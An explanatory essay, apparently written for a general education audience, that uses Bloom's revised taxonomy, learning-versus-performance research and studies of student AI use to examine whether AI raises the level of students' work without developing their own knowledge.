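# Can AI raise the level of students' work while their knowledge stays undeveloped?

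## Two scales: how demanding the thinking is, and what the student knows

Students now use generative AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for much of their coursework. A first-year student can use one to produce a decent analysis of a dataset, or a critique of a court ruling, without having learned the statistics or the law behind it. Education researchers disagree about how this affects the student. The student may learn something along the way. But the work may also improve while the student's knowledge does not, which would make it hard for the student to notice the AI's mistakes.

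We need two scales to discuss this clearly. One is for the task's process level, which is the kind of thinking it requires, such as recalling a fact or judging an argument. The other is for the student's knowledge base, which is what the student knows unaided. Teachers already share a vocabulary for both, and most of it comes from Bloom's taxonomy.

### Bloom's taxonomy and its revision

Bloom's taxonomy is a scheme for classifying what teachers want students to learn. Benjamin Bloom, an examiner at the University of Chicago, started it partly so that examiners at different universities could save labor by trading exam questions. To do that, they needed agreed words for what a question tested. Bloom and his colleagues set out six classes in *Taxonomy of Educational Objectives* (1956), ordered from simple to complex: Knowledge, Comprehension, Application, Analysis, Synthesis and Evaluation.

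The book appeared in 22 languages. David Krathwohl, who worked on both the original and its revision, recalls in *A Revision of Bloom's Taxonomy* (2002) that people often used the book to classify what courses and tests covered, and almost always found a heavy emphasis on recall. Those findings gave reformers a reason to push for more demanding work.

Any learning objective has a verb, for what the student does, and a noun, for the subject matter. In "remember the law of supply and demand", the verb is "remember" and the noun is the law. Five of Bloom's six classes described only the verb, but the Knowledge class was flawed because it covered both the content and the act of recalling it. Anderson, Krathwohl and their co-authors separated the two in *A taxonomy for learning teaching and assessing* (2001). They turned the six classes into verbs, swapped the order of the top two, and gave knowledge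 its own scale.

| Process (2001) | Name in 1956 | What the student does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember | Knowledge (the recall part) | Retrieves something from long-term memory | State the formula for density |
| Understand | Comprehension | Works out the meaning of spoken, written or graphic material | Explain density in one's own words |
| Apply | Application | Carries out a procedure in a given situation | Compute a density from a mass and a volume |
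| Analyze | Analysis | Breaks material into parts and finds how they relate | Divide a research report into hypothesis, method, data and conclusion |
| Evaluate | Evaluation | Judges by criteria and standards | Decide whether a report's conclusion follows from its data |
| Create | Synthesis | Puts elements together into something new | Devise several hypotheses to explain an odd result |

The knowledge scale has four types. Factual knowledge covers terms and specific details. Conceptual knowledge covers how those details fit together in categories, principles and theories. Procedural knowledge is knowing how to do something in a subject, including the criteria for when a method applies. The 2001 team added metacognitive knowledge, which is knowledge about thinking in general and about one's own thinking, including the limits of one's knowledge.

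The six processes still run from simpler to more complex, but only on average. Explaining a difficult idea (Understand) can take more thought than doing a routine calculation (Apply), so the revised categories overlap. Whether a student must master the simpler processes before the more complex ones is disputed.

### Placing an objective in the table

The revision produces a table of 24 cells, with four types of knowledge as rows and six processes as columns. The noun in an objective determines the row and the verb determines the column. Krathwohl applies the table to a school unit on the Acts by which Britain's Parliament taxed its American colonies. Remembering the specific parts of the Acts goes under Remember and factual knowledge. Explaining their consequences for different groups of colonists goes under Understand and conceptual knowledge. Writing a persuasive editorial in the voice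 of a colonist goes under Create, and it takes up two cells because it draws on both factual and conceptual knowledge.

The objective "evaluate whether a t-test suits these data" is harder to classify and closer to university work. A t-test is a standard calculation for judging whether the gap between two averages is larger than chance variation would readily produce. The noun part of the objective is the fit between a method and a set of data. Anderson and Krathwohl list knowing which statistical procedure to use with the data from an experiment as an example of procedural knowledge, so the objective belongs in that row. The verb points to the Evaluate column.

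The verb is less reliable than it looks, though. Anderson and Krathwohl warn that many judgments fall outside Evaluate, such as a judgment about whether a procedure is appropriate for a specified problem. A judgment counts only if the student uses standards with clearly defined criteria, as when asking whether a method is the best way to reach a goal. Given an identically worded assignment, one student might run down a checklist (two groups? numerical scores?), which is probably nearer to Apply, since Anderson and Krathwohl's scheme puts choosing a procedure for an unfamiliar problem there. Another might compare the t-test with the alternatives by how well each handles a small sample and a few extreme scores, which is evaluating.

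Either way, the task presupposes a fair amount of knowledge. Suppose the data are the test scores of 15 students before a course and after it. The most familiar version of the t-test assumes two separate groups of people. Here the same people appear twice, so the better choice is the paired t-test, which works with each student's change. To see that, a student needs:

- factual knowledge, such as what statisticians mean by "independent" observations
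- conceptual knowledge of why two scores from one person tend to resemble each other, and how that alters the amount of chance variation to expect
- procedural knowledge of the conditions for each test, and of what to use when the data violate them.

Metacognitive knowledge also helps, because a student who knows she is unsure which t-test to use will look it up. A student with none of this knowledge sees only two columns of numbers and their averages. If she chooses the wrong t-test, any statistics program will still run it and print a result.

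### What the taxonomy classifies

The table sorts objectives and tasks. It does not measure what went on in a student's head. Bloom and colleagues wrote in 1956 that they were classifying intended behavior, and they accepted that what students actually do after a course may differ from it in kind as well as degree. Their example is two students who solve the same algebra problem, one from memory after meeting the identical problem in class, and the other by reasoning from general principles, having never seen it. When the group tried to sort real test questions, they found that they always had to know or assume what the students had studied before, because one student may need only recall to answer a question that takes another complex problem solving.

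AI adds a new case, in which the student neither remembers nor reasons because a machine solves the problem. A 2025 teachers' guide by Educators Technology, a website about classroom technology, lists activities for each level of the revised Bloom's taxonomy. Under Analyze, it suggests having AI identify the rhetorical techniques in writing samples and contrast different approaches to a mathematics problem. The AI does the analyzing in both activities, and the student may only read the result unless the teacher asks for more. Other suggestions leave more for the student to do. Under Evaluate, for instance, AI supplies the criteria and students judge the quality of a source themselves.

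The concept paper *Bloom Meets Gen AI* (2025) illustrates the same problem with the question "Explain what is photosynthesis". One student copies the AI's answer, which the paper calls "ventriloquising" and proposes as a new level below Remember. Another student writes a prompt, analyzes the output, decides what to change and checks it against other sources, which is arguably harder than answering from memory. The two students may hand in much the same paragraph, so the paper recommends that teachers also assess how students produced their answers. It offers no data on how many students work in each way.

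The problem now affects every column of the table. According to the same paper, Nguyen and colleagues found in 2023 that AI tools struggled with assignments that required theory-based arguments and relevant references. The leading systems of late 2026 handle such assignments well. They also solve most undergraduate problem sets, write and run working code, and turn raw data into a finished report with charts and a discussion of limitations. They still make mistakes, which tend to be written as confidently as everything else. For typical coursework, the process level of what a student hands in is therefore weak evidence of what that student knows.

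### Performance and learning

Psychologists drew a related distinction long before AI. In *Learning Versus Performance*, Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) define learning as relatively permanent change in behavior or knowledge that carries over to new situations. Performance is what an observer can measure during practice or immediately after it. They review decades of experiments in which one changed without a matching change in the other.

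In one of these, by Rohrer and Taylor, students learned to calculate the volumes of four differently shaped objects. One group worked through four problems on the first shape, then four on the next, and so on. The other group got the problems in a mixed order. The first group solved more problems during practice. A week later the mixed-order group did better, so a teacher who had looked only at the practice session would have picked the worse method.

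Learning can also occur without showing in performance. In a 1930 study, Tolman and Honzik let some rats wander a maze for ten days without reward, and the rats made many errors. When the researchers added food on the eleventh day, errors fell almost at once to about the level of rats that had found food there from the start, because the unrewarded rats had already learned the maze.

Soderstrom and Bjork add that learners often mistake good results during practice for learning, and that some then prefer the less effective way of studying. None of these experiments involved generative AI, so they can't show that AI harms learning. They do establish that better work during an assignment is poor evidence of learning, even when the work is entirely the student's own.

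*Partners in Cognition* (Salomon, Perkins and Globerson, 1991) draws a similar line for computers, separating effects *with* a technology from effects *of* it. Effects with a technology occur while the person is using the machine. Effects of it, also called "cognitive residue", are what the person keeps and can use later without the machine. *Novel Constructivist Learning Environments and Novel Technologies* illustrates the difference with a metronome: playing the piano more rhythmically while it ticks is an effect with the metronome, as opposed to an improvement in the pianist's own playing.

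When the technology is AI, an effect with it is a change in aided performance, which is how well a student does a task while the AI is available, and an effect of it is a change in unaided performance, once the AI is gone. Using AI counts as augmentation if it leaves unaided ability higher than it would otherwise have been, and as substitution if it raises aided performance but leaves unaided ability lower.

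An unaided test doesn't always measure learning. A quiz that students take without AI five minutes after an AI-assisted lesson still measures performance by Soderstrom and Bjork's definition, because it comes immediately after practice. To show learning, a test must be both unaided and delayed, or must ask students to apply what they know to something new.

How much the residue matters depends partly on values. Salomon and colleagues asked whether intelligence belongs to the individual or to the joint system of person and machine, and they set out a view for each answer. Perkins (1993) later concentrated on effects with technologies, treating thinking as something people spread across other people, notes and tools. On that view, an engineer who always works with software should perhaps be judged while using it. This position is reasonable when the tools will always be available and someone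 competent will check the results. It is harder to hold for a student if checking the AI's results is what the student has to learn. Salomon and colleagues also argued that neither kind of effect is automatic, since both depend on the person's "mindful engagement" with the machine.

### Effect sizes in standard deviations

Experiments on AI and learning use different tests, so researchers often convert results into a common unit, the standard deviation (SD), which measures how spread out a group's scores are. Suppose a class averages 70 points on an exam with an SD of 10. If the scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of the students score between 60 and 80. If a similar class studies with AI and averages 73, the effect is 3 points divided by 10, or 0.3 SD. That would move a student from the middle of the first class to ahead of about 62% of it. On a different exam with an SD of 4 points,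 a gap of 1.2 points would also be 0.3 SD. If the AI class had instead averaged 68 on the first exam, the effect would be −0.2 SD.

A gain measured in SDs depends on how spread out the scores are. In a selective class with an SD of 5, the same 3-point gain becomes 0.6 SD, although nobody has learned any more. An effect size also doesn't show whether students had AI during the test. The essay *The Wrong Test* (2026) points to this problem in a review by Deng and colleagues, who pooled studies of ChatGPT in education and found a positive effect on performance. Of the 51 studies behind that estimate, nine let students use ChatGPT during the assessment, 33 did not report whether they did, and only nine clearly prohibited it. Bauer and colleagues (2025), whose critique the Technical University of Munich summarizes in *Looking beyond the hype*, likewise object to optimistic conclusions based on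 how well students perform with AI support.

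## The argument, premise by premise

The worry that AI improves students' work while their knowledge stays undeveloped rests on an argument with five steps:

1. With AI, students hand in work of a high process level.
2. The AI does much of the thinking that earns the work that level.
3. The student's conceptual and procedural knowledge therefore does not grow as it would have.
4. Checking the AI's output takes that same knowledge.
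5. So the student cannot check the output, and the high level belongs to the student with the tool.

Most people who make the argument combine several of its steps. For example, KQED's news article *'Metacognitive Laziness'* quotes a 2025 warning from Anthropic, the company behind Claude, that AI could become a "crutch" and stifle the "foundational skills needed to support higher-order thinking". That warning includes steps 2 and 3 and something close to step 4.

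Step 3 of the argument has two weaknesses. First, its "therefore" doesn't necessarily follow. A student who lets the AI do the thinking on an assignment may still build the same knowledge in other ways, for instance by studying the AI's explanation and then trying a second problem by hand. Second, the step compares her with how she would have done without AI, which depends on whether she would have worked through the problem for a week or copied a friend's answer.

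The other weak inference is from step 3 to step 5, because students can learn less than they would have without AI and still know enough to check its work. A third-year statistics student can let an AI run an analysis, learn nothing from it, and still recognize a bad one. The argument is strongest for beginners, who don't yet know enough to check the work and must learn more before they can.

### Three meanings of "AI raises the process level"

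Step 1 is about what students hand in. But people who say that AI raises the process level of students' work sometimes mean what the students do, or what they become able to do:

- **Product:** the work is of a higher level than the student would have produced alone. A grader can establish this by reading it.
- **Activity:** the student herself spends more of her time analyzing, evaluating or creating. To establish this, researchers need a record of how she worked.
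- **Ability:** the student becomes able to do higher-level tasks unaided. This takes a later test without AI.

The product claim is step 1, and it is consistent with all the later steps. The activity claim counts against step 2. If a student leaves the arithmetic to the AI and spends the hour comparing two interpretations of the result, she may do more high-level thinking than she would with a calculator. The ability claim contradicts step 3, at least for tasks like data analysis, where it's hard to see how someone could get better at working without AI unless they knew more about the subject.

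Optimists mistake an improvement in students' essays for an improvement in their thinking. In an experiment with 117 Chinese students that KQED describes, the group with ChatGPT improved their essays the most but learned no more about the topic than the others. Pessimists are too quick to conclude that when the AI produces an analysis, the student did none herself and so can't analyze. She may have sketched her own analysis before asking, or critiqued the AI's afterwards.

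### A first-year student's regression

Suppose a first-year student has an assignment to find out whether tutoring helps, using a file on 200 people at a college. The file lists each person's exam score, how many tutoring sessions they attended, and their grade the year before. She uploads it and asks an AI to choose a suitable regression, run it and interpret the result.

A regression estimates how much an outcome, here the exam score, differs on average between people who are one unit apart on something else, here one tutoring session. Adding another variable, such as last year's grade, restricts the comparison to people who had similar grades.

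The AI chooses a linear regression that includes last year's grade. The estimate is 1.2 points per session, and the AI writes that each session "raises" exam scores by 1.2 points. The student pastes this into her report and hands it in. The calculation is fine, but it doesn't show that the sessions raise scores. More motivated students may attend more sessions and also study harder at home, and the file has no measure of motivation.

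Suppose instead that she questions every choice. She asks why the AI included last year's grade and what happens without it. The AI reruns the regression without the grade, and the estimate drops to −0.4, as if tutoring did harm. The AI explains that weaker students went to tutoring more often. For each extra session students attended, their grade the year before was 2 points lower on average. Among students who attended equally often, each extra point in last year's grade was associated with 0.8 more points on the exam. Leaving the grade out therefore shifts the estimate by 0.8 × (−2) = −1.6, from 1.2 to −0.4.

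She has now seen that an omitted variable can reverse a result. She asks whether motivation could distort the 1.2 in a similar way. The AI says it could, and she changes "raises" to "goes with".

| Part of the work | She hands everything over | She questions every choice |
|---|---|---|
| Remember what the statistical terms mean | AI | AI, then the student |
| Understand what "1.2 points per session" means | AI | AI explains, student rephrases |
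| Apply the method to the file | AI | AI |
| Analyze how sessions, earlier grades and scores relate | AI | Both |
| Evaluate whether the conclusion follows from the data | Nobody | Student, with the AI's help |
| Create the report | AI | Student rewrites the AI's draft |
| Factual knowledge: terms and notation | AI | Mostly AI |
| Conceptual knowledge: why an omitted variable distorts a result | AI | AI, then the student |
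| Procedural knowledge: which regression to use, and when | AI | Mostly AI |

The two reports might differ by one verb and a paragraph of caveats, and a grader could easily put both at the same process level, even though the student does very different work in each case. Only a later test could show whether her ability differs, for example one with a new file, a new omitted variable and no AI.

The questioning student is also a problem for the argument, because she started without the knowledge she needed. She needed only curiosity to ask "why did you include that?", and the answer gave her the idea she used to find the flaw. So a student can sometimes learn what she needs to check the work while she is checking it. But she had to trust the AI's explanation of omitted variables, and she could have missed a problem that she didn't ask about, such as a few extreme scores that produced most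 of the slope.

A weaker way to question an AI is to type "are you sure?" after every answer. The AI might then bring up motivation without being asked about it. The chat log would look much like the one above, but the AI would have done the evaluating. A study by Bo and colleagues of students debugging machine-learning code suggests that prior knowledge affects how students question an AI. As *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (2025) summarizes it, students who already understood the problem asked specific, planned questions and performed better. Those who didn't asked open-ended questions, and the AI led them down unproductive paths.

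Many users ask few questions of either kind when the AI delivers something that looks finished. *The AI Fluency Index* (Anthropic, 2026) examined 9,830 conversations that users of all kinds had with Claude during one week in January 2026. In the 12.3% where Claude produced something like a document or a piece of code, users gave more detailed instructions than in other conversations, but they were 5.2 percentage points less likely to point out missing context and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning. The differences are small, and some users may have tested the code or checked the document elsewhere. Step 5 also claims that users are unable to check, while the figures show only that fewer of them did so in the chat.

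### What the AI does for students

Step 2 is about what students actually let AI do. *Three Pathways of Student-AI Interaction* (2026) points out that AI can do cognitive work at every level, but that is not enough to establish step 2.

The best-known evidence comes from an Anthropic report of April 2025, *How University Students Use Claude*. Anthropic's researchers started with a million conversations from accounts with university email addresses, kept the 574,740 that looked like students' academic work, all from an 18-day period, and sorted these by Bloom's levels. *Anthropic on how university students are using generative AI* (2025), a post on an economics blog, quotes the results: Creating 39.8%, Analyzing 30.2%, Applying 10.9%, Understanding 10.0% and Remembering 1.8%. If each conversation got a single label, at most 7.3% were labeled Evaluating.

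Anthropic described this as an inverted pattern "exhibited by the AI", so the percentages describe what Claude did. Retellings have tended to omit that. The Decoder's *Students delegate higher-level thinking to AI, Anthropic study finds* gives 39.8% as the share of prompts in the Create category. The economics blogger concludes that students were "outsourcing" the higher-level tasks, which suggests that they would otherwise have done them. Some surely would have, but a student who asks Claude for a working app may never have planned to write one herself.

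Anthropic's low figure for Remembering also doesn't show whether students kept the basic work for themselves. When Claude writes a program, it has to produce the right syntax and apply standard methods, but a single label for the conversation would record only "Creating". The blogger suggests that students might still do the basic work themselves if AI's advantage over them is larger on high-level tasks than on simple ones. If so, they would still be practicing some of the basics, which would weaken step 3.

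Anthropic also found that about 47% of the conversations were "Direct", meaning that the student sought an answer or content with minimal engagement. Some of these look bad, such as requests for answers to multiple-choice questions on machine learning, or for rewriting a text to get past plagiarism detection. Others were ordinary questions about a concept. A longer exchange doesn't guarantee that the student did the thinking, either. Anthropic's examples of collaborative conversations include a request to solve statistics homework "with explanations", which can run over many turns while Claude does most of the work.

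This is decent evidence for step 2 and weaker evidence for step 1, because Anthropic could see what Claude produced but not what students handed in or whether a problem was graded homework or practice. The sample is also unusual. The Decoder notes that it leaned toward early adopters and may have included some university staff. Computer science students made up well over a third of the users, compared with about 5% of US students.

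In *AI in the Wild*, Karidi, Amir and Roll (2026) found a very different distribution in 2,078 chat logs from 821 undergraduates in six courses at the Technion, a technical university in Israel. They labeled each message by what the student was asking for. Most messages fell under Understand and Apply. Evaluate and Create were substantial minorities, and Analyze was rare.

Part of the gap probably comes from the courses, since three mathematics courses supplied 1,755 of the logs. Different definitions also contribute. Karidi and colleagues use Analyze only for requests to take apart or interpret an existing text, argument or other piece of work, and they count a request to explain a concept as Understand. Anthropic's Analyzing category included conversations about legal concepts, some of which might have counted as Understand in the Technion study.

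Even these labels don't measure the student's own thinking. "Solve this integral" counts as Apply and "Is my solution correct?" counts as Evaluate, although in both cases the student is asking the AI to do that work. What the request is about is more informative. About half of the interactions concerned the task or the subject in general, roughly 30% something the AI had already written, and roughly 20% the student's own work. A student who asks where her own solution went wrong has at least attempted one, which the Bloom label alone doesn't show. The percentages are rough, because students submitted their logs voluntarily for a little course credit and an AI model assigned the labels without a check against human coders.

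Other records also show a lot of answer-seeking, but less wholesale delegation than one might expect. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) covers 500 conversations from several educational platforms. Answer-seeking was 92.0% on StudyChat, where students could use the chatbot without restrictions, and 66.5% on platforms that constrained it. Yet human raters gave the lowest possible score for dependence on the AI for assignments to 81% of the conversations they rated.

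Students' own accounts are milder still. Yael Erez and Orit Hazzan describe a Technion survey in CACM's *Students in Advanced Computational Fields Are Accelerated Early Adapters of Generative AI*. Among first-years in computing-heavy fields, 66% used AI to understand course material and 33% used it for help with homework. In other science and engineering fields, the figures were 49% and 54%. A study that the labor-economics institute IZA summarizes found that students often describe AI as an "on-demand tutor" and hand over whole tasks mostly when their workload is overwhelming. Students may prefer to report the respectable uses.

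Usage has also shifted since April 2025. In the January edition of its Economic Index, a series on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) tracked "directive" conversations, in which the user hands over a task with little back-and-forth. Among all users, not only students, the share of these conversations rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August, then fell to 32% in November. A figure like 47% from one 18-day window could therefore be quite different a few months later.

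The June edition has the newest figures for coursework, grouped by type of output rather than Bloom level. Anthropic (2026) found that 21% of coursework conversations produced documents or reports, 6% produced academic papers, and 20% produced explanations. So it is common for students to want a finished text and also common for them to want an explanation, and step 3 is much more plausible for those who want a finished text.

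Usage logs don't record what students do outside the chat window. Vivian (2025), in *From Artificial Intelligence to Real Dummies*, instead draws on two years of observing 70 first-year computer science students in a 180-hour programming course. Vivian concludes that generative AI lets students skip comprehension, application and analysis and substitute its results for their own effort, which could undermine the order of Bloom's levels.

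These students suit the argument because, as beginners in programming, they have the least knowledge with which to check AI's output. The observations support step 2 for one group in one course. They support step 3 much less strongly, although Vivian raises concerns about the erosion of critical thinking and problem-solving. Some first-years have always struggled to learn to program, and watching students skip steps can't show how much more they would have learned without AI. To find that out, researchers need to compare them with similar students who worked without AI, using a test that both groups take unaided.

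### What would refute each step

Steps 1 to 3 are empirical. Step 1 would be false if graders who didn't know which students had used AI found no difference in process level between work done with AI and work done without it. This result is unlikely for ordinary coursework with the AI systems of late 2026, though the difference may be small for students who already write at the level of the AI-assisted work.

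Refuting step 2 would take a fuller record than a chat log, such as screen recordings or recordings of students thinking aloud as they work. If these showed students doing most of the analyzing and judging themselves, while the AI did the arithmetic and tidied the prose, step 2 would be false for those students. It could still be true for others in the same class.

Step 3 makes a causal claim, so the best test is an experiment that randomly assigns students to work with or without AI and later examines all of them without it. Step 3 fails if the AI group does as well or better. The result would apply only to the kind of AI use in the experiment, since students who get hints from an AI might do as well on the exam as those who worked without it, even if students who get answers do worse.

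Step 4 is partly a matter of what checking means, since a student needs criteria to judge whether a method suits the data. Whether those criteria must come from the student's own knowledge is an empirical question, which researchers can test by planting errors in an AI's output. If students who know little of the subject, perhaps helped by a textbook or a second AI, found as many errors as students who know it well, step 4 would be false as it stands.

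Step 5, the conclusion, follows only if step 3 leaves students with less knowledge than they need according to step 4. It can also be tested directly by giving work containing the same planted errors to students who learned with AI and students who learned without it. If both groups caught most of the errors, the conclusion would be wrong, whichever premise was false. Step 5 also makes a claim about whom the high level belongs to, and the evidence for judging that is how well students perform without help.

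## Whether the knowledge has to come first, and be the student's own

Step 4 of the argument, that checking an AI's output takes conceptual and procedural knowledge, usually comes with two assumptions. The first is that a student has to learn the basics of a subject before she can analyze or evaluate anything in it. If that is false, she could start by evaluating and pick up the basics along the way. The second is that the knowledge has to be in her own head, even if her phone can produce it within seconds. If that is false, she may never need to learn the basics at all.

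### The case for learning the basics first

In *Examining the Relationship Between Fact Learning and Higher Order Learning*, the psychologist Pooja Agarwal (2011) writes that Bloom and his colleagues designed their taxonomy as a series of steps, assuming that students must master the skills in one category before they can manage the next.

Many cognitive psychologists defend some version of the view that students must first have knowledge of their own. Daniel Willingham argues in *Critical Thinking* that a student who is repeatedly reminded to look at issues from multiple perspectives will learn that he ought to, but won't be able to do it for an issue he knows little about. He gives his reasons at more length in *How Can Educators Teach Critical Thinking?* (2020), a column in the magazine American Educator.

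Knowledge helps people recognize what kind of problem they have. In one experiment, people had to work out how to destroy a tumor with rays that also harm healthy tissue. Some had just read a story with the same solution, in which rebels attacking a fortress split their force and converged from several directions. The story didn't help until the researchers mentioned that it might be useful, and then nearly everyone solved the problem. These people had the idea they needed but hadn't thought to use it. People stop having this difficulty after a lot of practice on problems of the same type.

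Knowledge also saves room in working memory, where people hold and manipulate information. A chess expert sees a king, a castle and three pawns in a corner as a single defensive unit, while a beginner has to keep track of five pieces.

General rules of good thinking are often useless without specific knowledge. Science students learn that a control group should match the treatment group in everything except the treatment. Nobody can match everything, so the experimenter has to know which characteristics matter. For an experiment on learning, that means knowing the research on learning and memory. Knowledge of a neighboring field may not be enough. Neurologists, for example, do not diagnose heart cases well.

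I take all of this as strong evidence that people need knowledge in order to think well.

This is weaker evidence about the order in which students should acquire knowledge. A student may need to understand omitted variables when she evaluates a study and still have learned about them by evaluating studies. Willingham himself advises choosing the tasks students should be able to do, identifying the knowledge those tasks require, and teaching both over several years. Young children can take part too.

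Ana Useche, an instructional designer, takes a stricter view in an article for the Online Learning Consortium, arguing that students cannot meaningfully use AI for critical evaluation until they have mastered lower-level skills on their own. The evidence for this is thin. Useche cites an engineering instructor who got better work than ever from students who used AI, but they didn't learn some of the things that earlier students had, and some became worse at writing pseudocode, a plain-language sketch of a program. The anecdote is worrying, but it doesn't show that students needed the skills they missed before they could evaluate anything. Useche also relies on a 2024 list of AI's weaknesses, including poor planning and reasoning, that no longer describes the leading systems.

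Zaphir and Hansen (2024), in *The trouble with Bloom's taxonomy in an age of AI*, argue that thinking skills are interrelated and don't build on one another in steps. Their example is the task "Define life", which takes a fair amount of analysis and judgment to answer well, even though it looks like a simple test of understanding. A good answer has to deal with awkward cases such as ecosystems and stars.

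AI has also changed the order in which students work. In the Education Week opinion piece *Bloom's Taxonomy Needs an Update for the AI Age*, Schoonover (2026) points out that a student can now create a text or an image almost at once, with a single prompt. Creation used to be the last step but now comes early, and the student then alternates between judging the result and prompting for a new one. Schoonover would replace the taxonomy's usual pyramid with a spiral.

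But this claim is about the order of work, and a student can write a draft first without having learned anything. Schoonover still calls remembering and understanding "continuous prerequisites" and wants students to build competence without AI before they work with it. The article's example fits that advice. An imaginary seventh-grader reviews his notes on Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery, and drafts an argument for including her in a museum exhibit before asking an AI for feedback. Because he did the reading, he notices that the feedback gives the wrong number of people freed and the wrong reward for Tubman's capture.

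### Fact quizzes and higher-order quizzes

In three experiments, Agarwal directly tested whether factual knowledge has to come first. The experiments later formed the basis of a journal article, *Retrieval practice & Bloom's taxonomy* (Agarwal, 2019). If a base of facts supports higher-level thinking, strengthening students' memory of the facts should improve their answers to higher-level questions. Retrieval practice, or answering questions from memory instead of rereading, is a reliable way to strengthen memory.

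In the first experiment, 48 college students read eight passages of about 1,000 words, each giving two sides of a debate, such as whether welfare does more harm than good. They then did nothing more with two of the passages, reread two, took a fact quiz on two and a higher-order quiz on two. All the questions were multiple-choice, and students saw the correct answer after each one. A fact question might ask for an author's stated main reason for opposing welfare. A higher-order question might ask students to infer how that author would react to losing a job and needing welfare. Two days later, the students answered reworded versions of the questions.

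The second experiment used the same passages with 48 other students and included two quizzes on some of the passages. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after two days.

| Experiment | After reading the passage, students | Fact test | Higher-order test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | did nothing more | 54 | 44 |
| 1 | read it again | 54 | 49 |
| 1 | took one fact quiz | 78 | 46 |
| 1 | took one higher-order quiz | 53 | 72 |
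| 2 | took two fact quizzes | 90 | 48 |
| 2 | took one higher-order quiz | 54 | 77 |
| 2 | took two higher-order quizzes | 53 | 85 |
| 2 | took one quiz of each type | 78 | 71 |

After two fact quizzes, students knew 90% of the facts but got only 48% of the higher-order questions right. Adding a fact quiz to a higher-order quiz didn't help either. Students scored 71% with the fact quiz and 77% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Fact quizzes also didn't seem to free up working memory. Students in the first experiment rated the effort of each question from 1 to 9. On the higher-order test, the average was 4.97 after a fact quiz and 4.80 after rereading, but 3.96 after a higher-order quiz.

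The third experiment was run in sixth-grade social studies classes, with 88 students in the main analysis. On the higher-order test, students got 56% right on material without quizzes, 75% after three higher-order quizzes, and 82% after three quizzes that mixed fact and higher-order questions. The 7-point advantage of mixed quizzes hints that facts help younger students with harder questions, but it was only marginally significant. No group took fact quizzes alone, so the evidence that fact quizzes don't improve higher-order scores comes entirely from the college students.

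Agarwal's result conflicts with Willingham less than Learning and the Brain's *Factual Knowledge Must (Not?) Precede Higher Order Thinking* suggests. All the evidence on fact quizzes alone comes from college students, who read each passage for up to six minutes before taking any quiz. With these students, Agarwal compared practicing the facts with only reading them. She did not test students who hadn't seen the facts at all, and a student who pastes an AI's analysis into her report may not have read anything.

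Some of the gain from higher-order quizzes may also come from remembering answers, because the final questions were reworded but not new, and students had already seen the right answers. Agarwal acknowledges this and recommends that future studies use greatly reworded or new questions. The multiple-choice format is another weakness. In a study described in American Educator, college students who thought aloud while answering multiple-choice items from a national history test showed little critical thinking and often gamed the questions.

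Still, the result weakens the case for drilling students on facts first and expecting the thinking to follow. The Learning Scientists' *Retrieval Practice and Bloom's Taxonomy* advises teachers not to hold back higher-order questions because they worry that students need factual ones first. That seems right for students who have at least read the material, but it doesn't support letting an AI answer those questions. Agarwal's students improved on the type of question they had practiced themselves, and barely at all on the other type.

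### Letting a machine do the routine steps

Agarwal's students had no tool to help them. *Resequencing Skills and Concepts in Applied Calculus* (Heid, 1988) tested a case much closer to AI, in which a computer did the procedures while students learned the concepts.

A traditional calculus course spends much of its time on routine manipulation, such as finding derivatives by hand. Heid studied two college classes, with 39 students in total, that used graphing and symbol-manipulation programs for this work during the first 12 weeks of a 15-week course while they studied the concepts. They practiced the routine skills only in the last three weeks. These students understood the concepts better than a class of 100 that had practiced the skills for all 15 weeks, and they did almost as well on a final exam of routine skills.

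Suppose a firm's profit from selling *q* units is 40*q* − *q*². A program can find the derivative, 40 − 2*q*, but the student has to know that the derivative is the rate at which profit changes as sales grow, and that profit peaks where this rate reaches zero, at 20 units. She can learn this without being able to find the derivative herself, and the technique may make more sense later, when she knows what it is for.

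So procedural knowledge doesn't always have to come before conceptual knowledge. But the 39 students split between two classes may have had more of their teachers' attention than students in a class of 100, which could explain part of their better understanding. It is still striking that the two groups had similar exam scores when one had five times as many weeks of practice.

There is much more evidence on pocket calculators. In *Model for meta-analysis of research in education*, Hembree (1984) combined 79 research reports on calculators in school mathematics, from kindergarten to Grade 12. When students used calculators alongside traditional instruction, the average student's unaided pencil-and-paper skills improved, both in routine exercises and in problem solving. The exception was Grade 4, where sustained calculator use appeared to damage basic skills.

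Hembree's finding for Grade 4 fits the idea that a tool does the most harm when it takes over a skill students are currently learning, since many children that age are still learning to multiply and divide on paper. That explanation is a guess, and an odd result in one grade out of thirteen could also be a quirk of the particular studies.

An earlier review of 34 studies, *The Impact of Electronic Calculators on Educational Performance*, is less encouraging. It found support for benefits in computation, especially when students could also use the calculator on the test, but minimal support for benefits in conceptual understanding. Scores from tests taken with a calculator measure only aided performance. The review also suggests that taking away the arithmetic doesn't automatically lead students to think about the concepts, which were the focus of the course Heid's students took.

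### What is different about handing over the whole task

In both the calculus course and the calculator studies, the tool took over a narrow set of steps.

| Case | What the tool did | What was left for the student | When students practiced the skipped skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heid's calculus course | Routine manipulation | Learning what the results mean | In the last three weeks |
| Calculators in school | Arithmetic | Choosing the calculation and interpreting the answer | Alongside, in traditional lessons |
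| AI writes the whole assignment | Everything from choosing a method to writing the conclusion | Possibly only reading the result | Only if the course makes them |

A teacher could copy Heid's design with AI. In a statistics course, the AI might run every regression for 12 weeks while students argue about what the results mean, and students could then spend three weeks learning to choose and run regressions themselves. But in 1988 students had to do the interpretation themselves, because software that found derivatives couldn't also explain what they meant for the firm. Today's AI can do both, so students have to refrain from asking it for the interpretation, or the teacher has to have them work where they can't ask.

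Calculators also differ from AI in reliability. A calculator almost never makes an arithmetic mistake, so a wrong answer usually means that the student pressed the wrong key or chose the wrong operation. She can rely on it even if she can't check long division herself. When an AI chooses the method and interprets the result, it can get either step wrong, and the student has no similar assurance that it is right.

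Some teaching methods give students demanding work before they have the knowledge it calls for, without using any tool. In what the learning scientist Manu Kapur calls "productive failure", students attempt a problem themselves before anyone has taught them the method, usually fail, and then get the lesson from a teacher. Their failed attempts are meant to prepare them to understand the explanation. If an AI solves the problem at the outset, students have no failed attempt to learn from.

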